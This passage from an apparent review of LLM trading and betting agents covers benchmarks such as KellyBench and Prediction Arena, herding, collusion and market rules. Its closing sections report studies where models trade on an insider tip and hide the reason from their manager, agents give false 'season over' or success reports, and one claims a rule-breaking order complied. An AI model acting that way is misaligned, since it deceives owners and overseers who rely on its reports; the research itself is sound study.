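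Agents followed numbers meant as loose guidance as if they were rules. The team had suggested how often, at a minimum, agents should do nothing at each level of the trading activity slider, and the agents treated these minimums as targets. Agents at level 5, the most active setting, then traded in 8.3% of their turns, less than agents at level 3 (10.7%) or level 4 (12.9%). Replacing the numbers with comparisons in words restored the intended order. Some agents also read "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold equal thirds, and kept trading to restore that balance.

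Some agents traded on a fixed schedule, giving reasons such as that their last trade was "6 ticks ago". The team banned this and removed repetitive entries from the agents' memory. It saw less of the behaviour afterward but didn't publish how much less.

Hard limits would have caught hardly any of these mistakes. An agent that sells a permitted coin because of a rule that doesn't exist has still placed a valid order. A betting agent that misreads how a tie pays out could lose money for months without exceeding its maximum stake.

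The 33% example also complicates the advice in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* to set limits in both the prompt and the account. Stating a limit in the prompt saves the agent from writing orders that the software will reject, but the agent may start to treat a 5% maximum as the normal stake. An owner can check for this by comparing the agent's stakes with and without the number in the prompt.

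### When the sliders and the text disagree

The same team's September 2026 follow-up, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, compares DX Terminal Pro with a successor called DXAP. DXAP's agents traded contracts on crypto prices, mostly with pretend money, and lost money overall. Their owners had similar sliders and could also write strategies.

In DX Terminal Pro, the sliders mostly overrode owners' written strategies. Agents at the lowest activity setting traded in 1.51% of their turns. The rate was 3.95% for those whose owners had also written insistent strategies, still far below the 16.8% for agents at the highest setting. In DXAP, by contrast, agents traded much more often than the slider indicated if the written strategy demanded it.

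An owner could not have predicted this from the controls, which looked much the same in both systems. Someone who sets trading activity to 1 probably thinks the setting is binding, but in both systems the model could trade more than it implied. If an owner wants no more than three bets a day, the software should count the bets and reject the fourth. It should also point out contradictory settings before the agent starts, so the owner can decide which matters more.

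### Stating a risk and checking an order

DXAP's agents could trade with borrowed money. An agent with $100 could hold a position worth $500, and a price move of about 20% against it would wipe out the $100. The exchange closes the position before the loss goes further, which traders call liquidation.

The team tried requiring agents to calculate how far the price was from liquidation and state that distance before trading, but the agents did so in only 45% of cases. Their positions were the same size either way, which suggests that stating the risk did not restrain them. Of the positions with a stated distance, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. This difference does not show that stating the distance caused the liquidations, and the team thinks that agents stated it mainly when they were already trading aggressively.

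A check on orders that the agent had already written did somewhat better. A small language model read the agent's situation and its order, then estimated the risk of liquidation. When the check flagged the riskiest 10% of orders, it caught 71 of 205 liquidations. Flagging at random would have caught about 20, and a simpler statistical check caught 57. When the model read only the situation, it added nothing to the simpler check.

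The check missed 134 liquidations and flagged nearly 570 orders that did not end in liquidation, so it would be a poor basis for blocking trades automatically, but it could be used to help choose which orders a person reviews. With roughly 100 agents active at a time, it would have flagged about one order per agent per week. The team tested it on past orders and calls the result provisional because the check's advantage over the simpler one was barely distinguishable from chance.

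### How much of this applies to sports betting

The researchers built both systems and have an interest in concluding that the software around a model matters more than the model. DX Terminal Pro's trades are public on the blockchain, but the 99.9% figure comes only from the team's internal records. However, the team also retracted three of its earlier results and reported that the successor lost money.

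The findings about prompts probably carry over best, because a betting agent also receives a long text with fees, limits and past decisions, and the effect of the misplaced fee sentence did not depend on crypto. The exact percentages may not carry over, because nearly all the evidence comes from Qwen models and newer models may read prompts more reliably.

The liquidation results have no close equivalent in sports betting, since an ordinary bet involves no borrowing and cannot lose more than the stake. Some hard limits therefore work better in sport. An agent with $200 in open bets can lose at most $200 on them, so a cap on open stakes also caps the loss. A stop-loss works worse, because prices jump when something happens in the match. If an agent plans to sell a team's contract when it falls to 40 cents, the price may drop straight from 50 to 28 after the other team scores.

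Sports bettors may also have to build the limits themselves. DX Terminal Pro's vaults could block a withdrawal because the blockchain enforced their rules, but a bookmaker's login usually lets anyone who has it do everything the customer can. An owner who wants the same protection has to keep the login away from the model, as Prediction Arena did.

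## How agents have lost money when left to themselves

No account in Prediction Arena broke the 15% cap, but all six lost between 16% and 31% of their money. A hard limit restricts the size of a loss but doesn't remove its cause. To find the causes, researchers have let agents bet or trade alone for weeks, or for a whole simulated season, and then read the logs.

### A simulated football season

The most detailed logs come from KellyBench, the football simulation that Grady and colleagues published in April 2026. Each agent started with £220 and went through the 120 matchdays of the 2023–24 Premier League season in order. On each matchday, it saw the bookmakers' odds from just before kick-off and had to bet at least a penny on a home win, a draw, an away win, or whether a match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It had match results going back to 1993, player data going back to 2008,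 and a computer for writing and running forecasting programs, but no internet access. New results and statistics arrived after each matchday.

Five models each played the season five times, making 500 to 1,000 tool calls per run. An earlier version of the paper had only three runs per model and included some models that could barely finish the season, so its figures differ from these.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything | Average number of bets | Log loss minus the market's |
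|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 115 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 202 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 221 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 360 | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 178 | +0.080 |

Three of the 25 runs made a profit and six lost the whole bankroll. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly better than Gemini and Kimi, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Opus could easily be due to chance.

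The last column compares the log loss of the agents' forecasts with that of the odds, on the bets the agents placed. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability assigned to the outcome that happened, so lower is better. All five models did worse than the odds. For a full Kelly bettor at odds with no margin, a log loss gap of 0.016 shrinks the bankroll by about 1.6% per bet, and a gap of 0.080 by nearly 8%. Grady and colleagues think these forecasts were the fundamental cause of the losses, and that bad staking often made the losses worse.

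The comparison understates the agents' overall accuracy because it covers only the bets they placed, where their estimates were most likely to be wrong. When GPT-5.4 tested its own program against the odds in one run, the gap was only 0.003.

An agent can lose most of its money just by betting often without an edge. Even a forecaster that matches the odds exactly loses money to the bookmaker's margin. With a margin of 5.3%, a bettor without skill loses about 5% of all the money staked, so the loss over a season depends on how much the agent bets. An agent that staked 5% of its current bankroll on each of 360 bets, Gemini's average number, would lose about 60% of its money on average, even with no staking errors. Gemini's real stakes varied, so this is not an estimate of what the margin cost it.

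### From a sensible plan to a bad bet

The season opened with newly promoted Burnley at home to Manchester City, the champions. In one run, Claude Opus's program gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of winning, while the odds of 8.0 implied 12.5%. The program calculated an edge of about 220% and staked £17 on Burnley, the correct quarter Kelly stake for that estimate. It split another £11 between a draw and fewer than 2.5 goals. City won 3–0, and the agent lost 13% of its bankroll on the first day.

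Promoted teams caused trouble in nearly every run because they had played few or no recent matches in the top division, and 22 of the 25 runs had no general method for handling them. Luton had last played there in 1992, before the data began. One GLM-5 run noticed this and wrote a rule to skip Luton, but kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United, the other two promoted teams. A Kimi run used Sheffield United's win rate over 30 years to calculate a 233% edge on the club, which was bottom of the league.

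Opus sometimes recognised that an edge like this was implausible but placed the bet anyway, reasoning that it should follow its model. The experiment's instructions may partly explain this, because they gave the agents a reason to ignore their own common sense. Grady and colleagues told the agents to follow a rules-based strategy and threatened to ban any that bet on intuition. This was meant to prevent cheating, since the matches had been played before the AI models were trained and the models could have remembered the scores. (GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it knew City had won 3–0, then decided not to use it.)

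Other losses came from technical errors that had little to do with football. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter Kelly stakes, but in one run its betting program never called it because the agent kept making formatting errors in its tool calls. It sent the same broken command about 50 times in a row. Then a garbled call staked £251 on a match between Burnley and Luton. This was 98% of the agent's bankroll, which had grown to about £256. The simulation checked only that a stake did not exceed the bankroll. A software limit of 5% of the bankroll per bet would have blocked this one.

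In seven of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code to size its bets with the Kelly criterion but did not use it when betting. In nine, the agent bet without Kelly or any other principled method, and some runs may belong to both groups. In one run, a Gemini agent staked 38% of its bankroll across 13 bets on the second matchday and never recovered. In another, the agent lowered its minimum edge to −10%, so it accepted bets with negative expected returns.

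In eight runs, the agent declared the season over while it was still going on. Kimi wrote six "final" summaries in one run as its bankroll fell from about £149 to £35, and it spent some 18 matchdays acting as if it had finished. In another run, the agent announced the end of the season 39 times while its bankroll dropped from £220 to £40. GLM-5 wrote three critiques of its own work in one run. It correctly blamed its losses on assuming that 25% of matches end in a draw and on overrating home teams, but it fixed neither problem. In another run, it described a 55% loss as a successful completion.

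This is a problem for an owner who supervises an agent by reading its reports. Kimi's owner would have thought the betting had stopped, and GLM-5's owner would have thought the agent was dealing with a fault it had found. The account balance would have been a better guide in both cases.

### Six real accounts on Kalshi

KellyBench used simulated money, while each of the six models in Prediction Arena had $10,000 of real money on Kalshi. Zhang and colleagues offered all six the same 29 series of markets, covering finance, crypto, weather, politics, entertainment, sport and AI. They instructed each model to trade independently and maximise its profit, and included a summary of its recent winning and losing patterns in the prompt.

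The 15% cap applied to what an agent had paid for its position in one market, not the position's current value. The agents could not borrow, add money or move it elsewhere, and software checked that they could afford each trade and its fees. People monitored the system but could not overrule a trade.

| Model | Trades | Return over 57 days | Settled positions that won | Largest fall from a peak |
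|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 30.9% | 16.3% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −20.0% | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 48.0% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 41.0% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 28.8% | 30.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 15.4% | 30.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of a model's first trade in a market mattered most, and that the amount of research made no difference. Six accounts are too few to establish either point. GLM-4.7 lost the least although it won fewer than a third of its settled positions. A win rate means little unless the prices paid are also known. Weather made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions, so the results reflect weather forecasting more than trading in general.

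The accounts lost money in different ways. GPT-5.2 never lost more than $124 on a settled position, so the cap hardly affected it, but its small losses added up to $2,050. Grok 4.20 was $1,555 ahead on 6 February, after 17 days of mostly correct predictions about weather and financial markets. Five days later its account fell by 9% in a little over five hours, when several related positions settled against it together. A cap on each market does not prevent this, because two bets on the same cold front can be in different markets. Raven-Agent's limit on positions that depend on the same event is designed to prevent such losses.

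The models also closed between half and five sixths of their positions before the outcome. Most models lost money on these early exits on average. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models sold their winners too soon or kept their losers too long, though each early exit also costs the gap between the buying and selling prices.

From 9 February, the same models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search for any market. The paper compares an average return of −1.1% there with −22.6% on Kalshi "over that same period", but the Kalshi figure is not for that period. It matches the average over all 57 days for five of the models, excluding Grok 4.1 Fast. For the closest period available, 15 February to 9 March, the paper's other figures imply an average loss on Kalshi of about 11% for all six models. The Polymarket average includes Grok 4.1 Fast, which made no trades there.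 Without it, the average is −1.4%.

A loss of 11% on Kalshi is much worse than one of 1.4% on Polymarket, but the five active models may have lost less on Polymarket partly because they bet less. Each made only about three trades a day there, compared with nearly ten on Kalshi. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that agents do better when they choose their own markets.

### Fivefold leverage in calm and wild markets

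*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* describes a larger set of records, from DXAP, the successor to DX Terminal Pro. Users created more than 500 agents, and each traded contracts on about 100 crypto prices in the summer of 2026. Most started with $10,000 of pretend money. From 8 June to 26 July, the agents together lost about $217,000, and they would have lost $148,000 even without fees. The simulation charged nothing for slippage and closed failing positions later than the real exchange would have, so real accounts would probably have done worse.

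Over four days in August, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders on the same exchange, who held their positions for about as long. The comparison is uncertain because the retail sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour better traders, and the agents made only 353 of the trades. Trades opened on the same day also tend to win or lose together, and the team warns that ignoring this makes margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the nine-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, which could be chance. The gap was much larger over a week, when 15% of the active agents were ahead compared with 53% of the retail accounts.

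The agents typically used as much leverage in volatile markets as in calm ones. Leverage is the size of a position divided by the money the trader puts up for it. The team sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the price had moved in the previous 24 hours. The median leverage was 5 in every group, although prices moved 5.7 times as much in the most volatile group as in the calmest. The median result was a loss of 0.1% in the calmest group and 1% in the most volatile, and liquidations rose from 0.7% of positions to 4.3%.

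The equivalent mistake in sports betting is to stake the same amount at all odds. With an edge of 5%, the Kelly stake is 5% of the bankroll at odds of 2.0 but only 1% at odds of 6.0, because a bet at longer odds loses more often. A better model might have adjusted leverage in a similar way, but in DXAP the owner's risk slider largely determined the leverage. The developers now recommend using ordinary code to reduce leverage in volatile markets, which they could have done in DXAP.

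Liquidations were 3.2% of positions but caused 74% of the gross losses. Most of them came from agents that followed a momentum strategy, buying what had recently risen, and had their trading frequency set to the maximum. These agents held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations, or 62%. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings held 411 positions and had no liquidations. Owners chose these settings, so the difference may partly come from other choices the same owners made.

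The agents also failed to keep gains. In 43% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours, but nearly half of those positions closed at a loss. These figures overstate how much the agents could have gained by timing their sales better, since nobody knows at the time which price will be the peak. The typical position lasted about two hours, so some of the peaks may have come after the agent had already sold.

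In a fairer test, the team recalculated the results of the same positions under a fixed rule that sold automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The average result improved by 0.39 percentage points per position, and about 60% of that improvement came from avoiding liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules the team tried made the agents profitable overall, since selling at a better time can reduce the losses from bets without an edge but can't create an edge.

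### Do language models chase losses?

A person who has lost several bets may raise the stakes to win the money back. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested whether language models do the same. They use "addiction" to mean behaviour that resembles the signs doctors look for in gamblers, and do not claim that a model feels a craving.

Six models played a simulated slot machine with a starting balance of $100. Each bet had a 30% chance of winning and paid three times the stake if it won, so a $10 bet lost $1 on average and the best choice was not to play. In half of the 19,200 games, the stake was always $10. In the other half, the model could bet anything from $5 to $100. It could stop at any time.

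The models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games when stakes were fixed, and in 5% to 72% when they chose their own stakes. The bankruptcy rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 0.4% to 72.3%. After a loss, models that chose their own stakes bet a share of their balance that was 58% larger on average. With fixed stakes, the share also rose by 10%, but only because $10 is a larger part of $90 than of $100.

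To test whether the ability to place larger bets explained the bankruptcies, Lee and colleagues gave both groups of models the same maximum. One group had to stake the maximum every round, while the other could stake any amount up to it. The group with a free choice made smaller bets but went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points, because it kept playing. With a $70 maximum, GPT-4o mini typically bet only $15 to $20, but for 17 to 20 rounds.

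In another experiment, Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games when the stake was fixed at $70, 5% when it chose one stake and kept it, and 85% when it could choose a new stake every round. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the decision after a loss, when gamblers chase their losses. But part of the difference comes from whether the model bets at all. In a related comparison, Llama placed a bet in only 56 of its 100 fixed-stake games, and Google's Gemma in only 21.

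In a separate game with three losing gambles and a safe way out, asking the models to set their own target also raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models raised that target during play in almost half of the games. This is a reason for caution about telling a betting agent to turn $200 into $300 by Sunday, although the experiment did not test targets set by an owner.

All six models were small or old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a slot machine offers players no edge. A current model that knows the odds may decline to play. But some of the newer models in KellyBench behaved similarly. One GLM-5 run built its bankroll up to £464, then kept betting on underdogs for the last 15 matchdays and finished with £155. A Kimi run staked everything on its final bet despite its own Kelly calculation. Telling the models to maximise expected value reduced the slot-machine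 problem, and a fixed staking rule in ordinary code would prevent most of it.

### Agents that made money or stopped betting

Some agents have made money on their own. The best-known case is Alpha Arena, a contest that the research firm Nof1 started on 18 October 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* asks whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. Six models each got $10,000 to trade crypto for 17 days without human input. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max made 22.3%, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, and DeepSeek also made a profit.

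The other four models lost heavily. The closing balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* add up to about $42,300, so the six accounts together lost almost 30%. GPT-5 lost the most, 59% by ForkLog's figures and more than 62% by Jiemian's.

Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* attributes Qwen's win to trading less and concludes that discipline matters more than prediction, but one run per model is too little evidence for that. The DXAP team found that identical agents could finish $88 down or $21 up depending on whether their schedules were shifted by 15 minutes, and that groups of agents with the same instructions ended up about $3,500 apart. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Benzinga that language models handle series of numbers poorly, and such series were almost all the contest gave them. He planned a second round with more statistical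 rigour.

The profitable KellyBench runs also look lucky. GPT-5.4's best run reached £496, lost most of it in the spring, and recovered with an £8.64 bet at odds of 10.0 on Arsenal's match against Aston Villa. That bet made £77.76, slightly more than the run's £75 profit for the whole season. Opus's best run relied on a program that had returned 9,858% in testing, because the match results had leaked into the test data. The run did well partly because it never staked more than 8% of its bankroll on a bet. When Grady and colleagues reshuffled Opus's daily results into 50,000 simulated seasons, about a third made money.

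Runs that found they had no edge provide better evidence of competence. The GPT-5.4 run that measured the gap of 0.003 spent about 160 tool calls building its forecasting program before it placed a bet. It found that it could not beat the odds, so it bet a penny on 60% of the matchdays. The Opus run that lost £28 on the opening match found that its program relied too much on home advantage, rebuilt it to start from the bookmakers' odds, and recovered from £135 to £219. Another Opus run cut its stakes from 25% of the Kelly amount to 15% after a series of losses.

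Some models in these runs could already refrain from betting when they had no edge, but they did not do so reliably. GPT-5.4 used one of its most elaborate strategies in its worst run, which lost 33%. It tracked four betting rules and switched to whichever had made the most money so far. A rule can easily lead for a while by luck, and the agent could have kept its money by not betting.

Grady and colleagues report that runs that fully adapted during the season lost 11% on average, while those that never adapted lost 70%. Adapting probably helps, but the stronger models adapted more often, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from adapting.

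### Which losses could better models avoid?

Newer models should make fewer of the mistakes that ruined Kimi. Garbled tool calls, forgotten functions and mistaken conclusions that the season was over are failures to carry out a long task, and GPT-5.4 and Opus already avoided ruin in all ten of their runs. Owners can also guard against such mistakes now by using ordinary code to calculate stakes, reject oversized bets and check whether the season is over.

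It is less clear how much newer models would improve the forecasts. The published results of KellyBench and Prediction Arena cover models from early 2026 or before. In the most recent comparison, in June 2026, the DXAP team gave 416 recorded trading situations to Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen 3.7 models. It found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, although Fable cost $204 to run and the cheaper Qwen model cost $8. Fable changed its choice in 35% of repeated situations, compared with 90% to 95% for the Qwen models, but consistent choices were no more profitable.

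The test covered only seven days of short-term crypto trading, where the team had found no information that predicted prices, so a stronger model would have had little advantage. Skill may matter more in football betting, and KellyBench provides some evidence that it does. When Grady and colleagues gave Opus the checklist that betting experts had written for grading strategies, its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. Giving it a library of more than 30 research papers did not help, and neither did running it in Claude Code. Opus seems to have needed guidance on which methods mattered, which a better model might not need.

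A human specialist with a week to prepare did slightly better, making 5.1%. The specialist tried around 260 features of the data, kept fewer than ten, and placed only 39 bets all season. By the specialist's own probabilities, a strategy like this would lose money 38% of the time, so the profit does not prove that anyone could beat these odds. Dixon–Coles, a statistical model from 1997, lost 15.4%, which was still better than three of the five AI models.

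Some of the losses came from the setup. The agents in KellyBench bet against odds from just before kick-off, which may already have reflected the line-ups, but the agents did not get the line-ups until after the match. They also bet at odds from the middle of the range that bookmakers offered, where margins ran from 2% to 7%. If the bettor without skill who stakes 5% of the bankroll 360 times could shop around for a 2% margin, the average loss would be about 30% instead of 60%.

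The agents in Prediction Arena traded at prices that could be out of date by the time they decided, and they could not leave an offer open at a better price. The agent in the profitable Kalshi trial by Gu and colleagues had more help from the software around it, which may partly explain why it did better, though the trial was small.

Better models cannot remove the losses that come from how the market works, because on an exchange one trader's profit is another's loss, and both pay fees. If everyone's agent improves, prices become more accurate, and an agent that would have had an edge last year may have none. A bookmaker can also use the same models to set its odds.

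The agent also has to earn back what it costs to run. Grady and colleagues put the price of one KellyBench season with a model like GPT-5.4 at about $2,000. Even an agent that matched the human specialist's 5.1% return would need a bankroll of about $39,000 to cover that. Cheaper models would lower the figure, but an owner with a few hundred dollars could still lose money overall on an agent whose bets make a profit.

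## Herding, manipulation, inside information and attacks on agents

An agent can also lose money because of what other people and agents do, and it can make money unfairly at their expense. Agents trading with real money have already rushed into the same trade, and outsiders have taken agents' funds. The evidence on collusion and inside information comes almost entirely from simulations. Nobody seems to have documented any of these problems with an agent that bets on sport.

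### Why agents make the same trade

On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in DX Terminal Pro bought the same memecoin, FEET, within one hour, although nobody had told them to act together. At the peak they made 441 purchases in a minute, according to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*.

Barton and colleagues gave all the agents the same model, prompt template and market data, so only the owners' settings and strategies and the agents' own histories differed. If the shared part of the prompt makes one coin look attractive, many of the thousands of agents that read it within minutes of each other will reach the same conclusion without communicating.

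People also rush into memecoins together, so the FEET episode does not show that agents herd more than people do. The team had no comparison group of agents running on different models.

The successor system, DXAP, provides better evidence of a cause. Its agents saw a list of nine crypto contracts: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. They opened 46.5% of their positions in contracts on the list, compared with the 8.9% expected if they had chosen at random. To test whether agents simply preferred contracts whose prices had moved a lot, the team compared the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, with the fourth-biggest, which was not. The two had similar market positions, but agents chose the third 1.75 times as often. A developer whose tool lists "today's top matches" could steer a fleet of betting agents in the same way, probably without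 meaning to.

Other signs of herding are weaker. The team counted 3,878 "sell cascades" in DX Terminal Pro, in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. But the agents took about 300,000 actions in 12 coins over 21 days, an average of eight per coin every ten minutes, so ten sales of a popular coin would not be unusual. The average overlap between two agents' portfolios also rose from 0.30 to 0.47, on a scale from 0 (no coins in common) to 1 (the same coins). But the event kept eliminating coins, and having fewer to choose from would increase the overlap by itself.

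Herding can make prices worse as well as costing the agents money. A market can produce a good price from poor forecasters if their mistakes cancel out, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this argument assumes the mistakes are independent. If n agents have errors of typical size s, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of c, the typical error of their average is:

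s × √(c + (1 − c)/n)

If 1,000 agents are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by only about 0.3 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 7 points, and adding another 1,000 agents would hardly improve it.

### Twenty agents in a thin sports market

Arora and Malpani note that trading in prediction markets can be thin or split among many related questions. Suppose a market on whether a player will win a minor tennis match has 200 contracts on offer at each of 50, 52, 54, 56 and 58 cents. Twenty people run the same agent, which estimates the player's chance of winning at 57%, and each agent tries to buy 100 contracts at no more than 56 cents.

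Suppose 20 agents share an estimate that a contract has a 57% chance of paying $1. The first two agents buy at 50 cents and the next two at 52. After eight agents have bought, no contracts are left below 58 cents, so the other twelve don't buy. The eight buyers paid 53 cents on average, so their expected profit before fees is 4 cents per contract. An agent trading alone would have expected 7. If the shared estimate is wrong and the true chance is 50%, the eight lose an average of 3 cents per contract, and those that try to sell early have to sell to the same few buyers.

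An owner who tests the agent alone will not see this problem, because a single agent always gets the 50-cent contracts. The price limit still prevents the worst purchases, but the owner cannot know how many other people run the same agent. A bookmaker would probably shorten the odds after a burst of identical bets, and might mistake the customers for an organised group and restrict them all.

Choosing a less popular model may not help much, since the four companies' models at the World Cup nearly always had the same favourite. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that AI systems reading the same prediction-market prices may also react alike at about the same time, though it presents the stronger versions of this idea as speculation. For example, early purchases could raise the price, and later agents could take the higher price as evidence and raise their estimates to match.

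### Learning not to compete

Two traders who know that an asset is underpriced make the most money together if both buy modestly, which keeps the price low. But each can make more by buying more than the other expects. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses a standard model of such a market, in which two traders who both hold back earn 12.5% more than they would by competing. The model's formulas imply that if one trader stops holding back for one round, that trader earns about 27% more than under competition, while the other earns about 16% less.

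*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that trading programs can hold back together without the agreement people would normally need. The simulated traders used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each action in each situation. The program tries actions at random at first, updates the table after each result, and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate.

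The programs stopped competing in two ways, depending on the market. Where there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the programs learned to trade gently after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one. A program that traded more aggressively than usual therefore set off aggressive trading that cost them all money, much like the punishment that holds a human cartel together.

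In noisier markets, the restraint came from a flaw in how the programs learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". If an aggressive trade did badly by chance, the program lowered its estimate of that trade and stopped trying it, so the estimate was never corrected. Estimates that were too high because of good luck did get corrected, because the program kept making those trades. The programs therefore discarded too many aggressive trades, and each profited from the others' restraint.

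Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is reasonable, especially for programs that only trade cautiously, but other traders get worse prices whatever the behaviour is called.

The distinction matters for the remedy, because a regulator can't break up a cartel that nobody is enforcing. Tran and Yu tested for enforcement by copying a running market, forcing one trader in the copy to deviate, and checking whether the other trader responded. In their main trading simulation, the Q-learning programs had moved 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, but the other trader never responded and deviating was profitable. A version that counted only immediate profit, and so could not be deterred by later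 punishment, competed even less. With less noise the other trader did respond, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable.

Language models that traded without special training showed no sign of punishing each other either. They earned no more than they would have under competition, and GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. The study covered two simplified markets and few of the newest models, so it does not rule out collusion elsewhere.

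Among programs that set prices, by contrast, Tran and Yu found that Q-learning programs did punish a rival that cut its price. GPT-5.2 fully matched a rival's price cut, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Using a more modern learning method, Frick (2026) found in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that learned punishments made undercutting unprofitable in 36% of simulations.

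Bookmakers set odds much as these programs set prices, so the risk of collusion may be greater among bookmakers than among bettors. Two bookmakers' pricing systems could learn to keep their margins at 7% instead of competing them down to 5%, and every betting agent would pay more. Nobody seems to have tested this with betting odds. Collusion among bettors would be harder to sustain because any newcomer who sees the same cheap contract can buy it.

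In a March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues write that both kinds of collusion arise more easily when programs use identical algorithms, though identical algorithms are not strictly necessary. They add that traders who build on the same foundation models could end up with similar systems by accident.

### Orders that break the rules

An agent can also break a market's rules by itself. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models $100,000 of pretend money and a set of trading rules, such as a ban on trading after a price had moved more than 10% in a day. The software rejected 8.9% of the orders from GPT-6 Astra and 11.5% of those from Claude Fable, mostly because they broke a market rule. In an earlier run, a DeepSeek model wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, past the 10% limit, but still tried to sell it and wrote that the order complied with all the rules.

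These were mostly failures to apply a rule, not attempts at manipulation. But an agent can produce records that look like manipulation without intending any. "Spoofing" means placing large orders that one intends to cancel, to give a false impression of demand. An agent that cancels and replaces its orders after every piece of news could leave similar records. "Wash trading" means trading with oneself to make a market look busy, and the Claude agent that accidentally traded with itself in TradeGauntlet did something close to it.

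An owner might ask a second AI model to watch for such problems. Luo and colleagues also tested this, and found that models became worse at spotting manipulation when the traders' names no longer revealed their roles. A conventional statistical detector did better on the same records. Claude Fable also accepted more of the forbidden orders when it could read the trader's explanation for them, although explicitly telling it to check the rules reduced this effect. The owner should therefore have the second model check the orders before it reads the trader's explanation.

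### Can agents learn from each other's trades?

A good market combines what different people know. If one trader hears that the goalkeeper is injured and another hears that the pitch is waterlogged, the price should come to reflect both facts, because each trader can learn from the other's buying and selling.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can combine their private information by trading. Three agents received different clues and then traded a contract that paid $1 or nothing. The three clues together always revealed which it would pay. In the easiest markets, an agent had to work out what one other trader knew. In the hardest, it had to reason about what the others knew about each other's clues.

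The first experiment, in January 2026, ran 1,772 markets with eight models, most of them small. In the two easier types of market, the median final price implied a probability of nearly 100% for the right answer. This fell to 73% in the hard markets and to 50%, no better than chance, in the hardest. Human subjects have trouble at a similar level of difficulty.

In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in all but the hardest markets. There they failed about as often, but prices tended to stay near 50% instead of settling near certainty on the wrong answer. Such failures are less dangerous because bettors are more likely to be cautious about a price of 50 cents than one of 95 cents.

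Letting the agents post messages to each other did not help. In 99% of the markets, the agents on average withheld information, writing more in their private notes than in their public messages. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and the agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when the market lasted nine rounds. In rounds 3 and 6 of those markets, they seem to have behaved as if the game were about to end. Galanis interprets this as following a pattern instead of planning ahead.

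The starting price had little effect on average, but it mattered in the markets where the truth was hardest to work out. Someone who pushes a price to a false level might therefore mislead agents most in those markets. Real sports markets also include people and statistical programs, which would correct some of these errors, so the results apply mainly to small markets where agents do most of the trading.

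### A tip the agent should not use

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and two colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio. *Artificial Insider* (Manabat, 2026) describes how they put the agent under pressure: a manager wrote that the company was doing badly, the agent failed to find good trades, and another employee predicted a market downturn. Then an employee told it about a secret merger and mentioned that trading on the news was not allowed. GPT-4 often bought the shares anyway, gave its manager a different reason, and sometimes repeated that reason when asked directly.

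GPT-4 is an old model, but newer ones have done the same. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They varied the pressure and the instructions, from a prompt that stressed ethics to one that asked for ruthlessness, and ran each combination 100 times.

| | One agent | Team of three agents |
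|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded on it, hid the reason and kept hiding it when asked | 31.0% | 62.2% |
| Traded on the tip when the company's survival was at stake | 41.5% | 95.6% |

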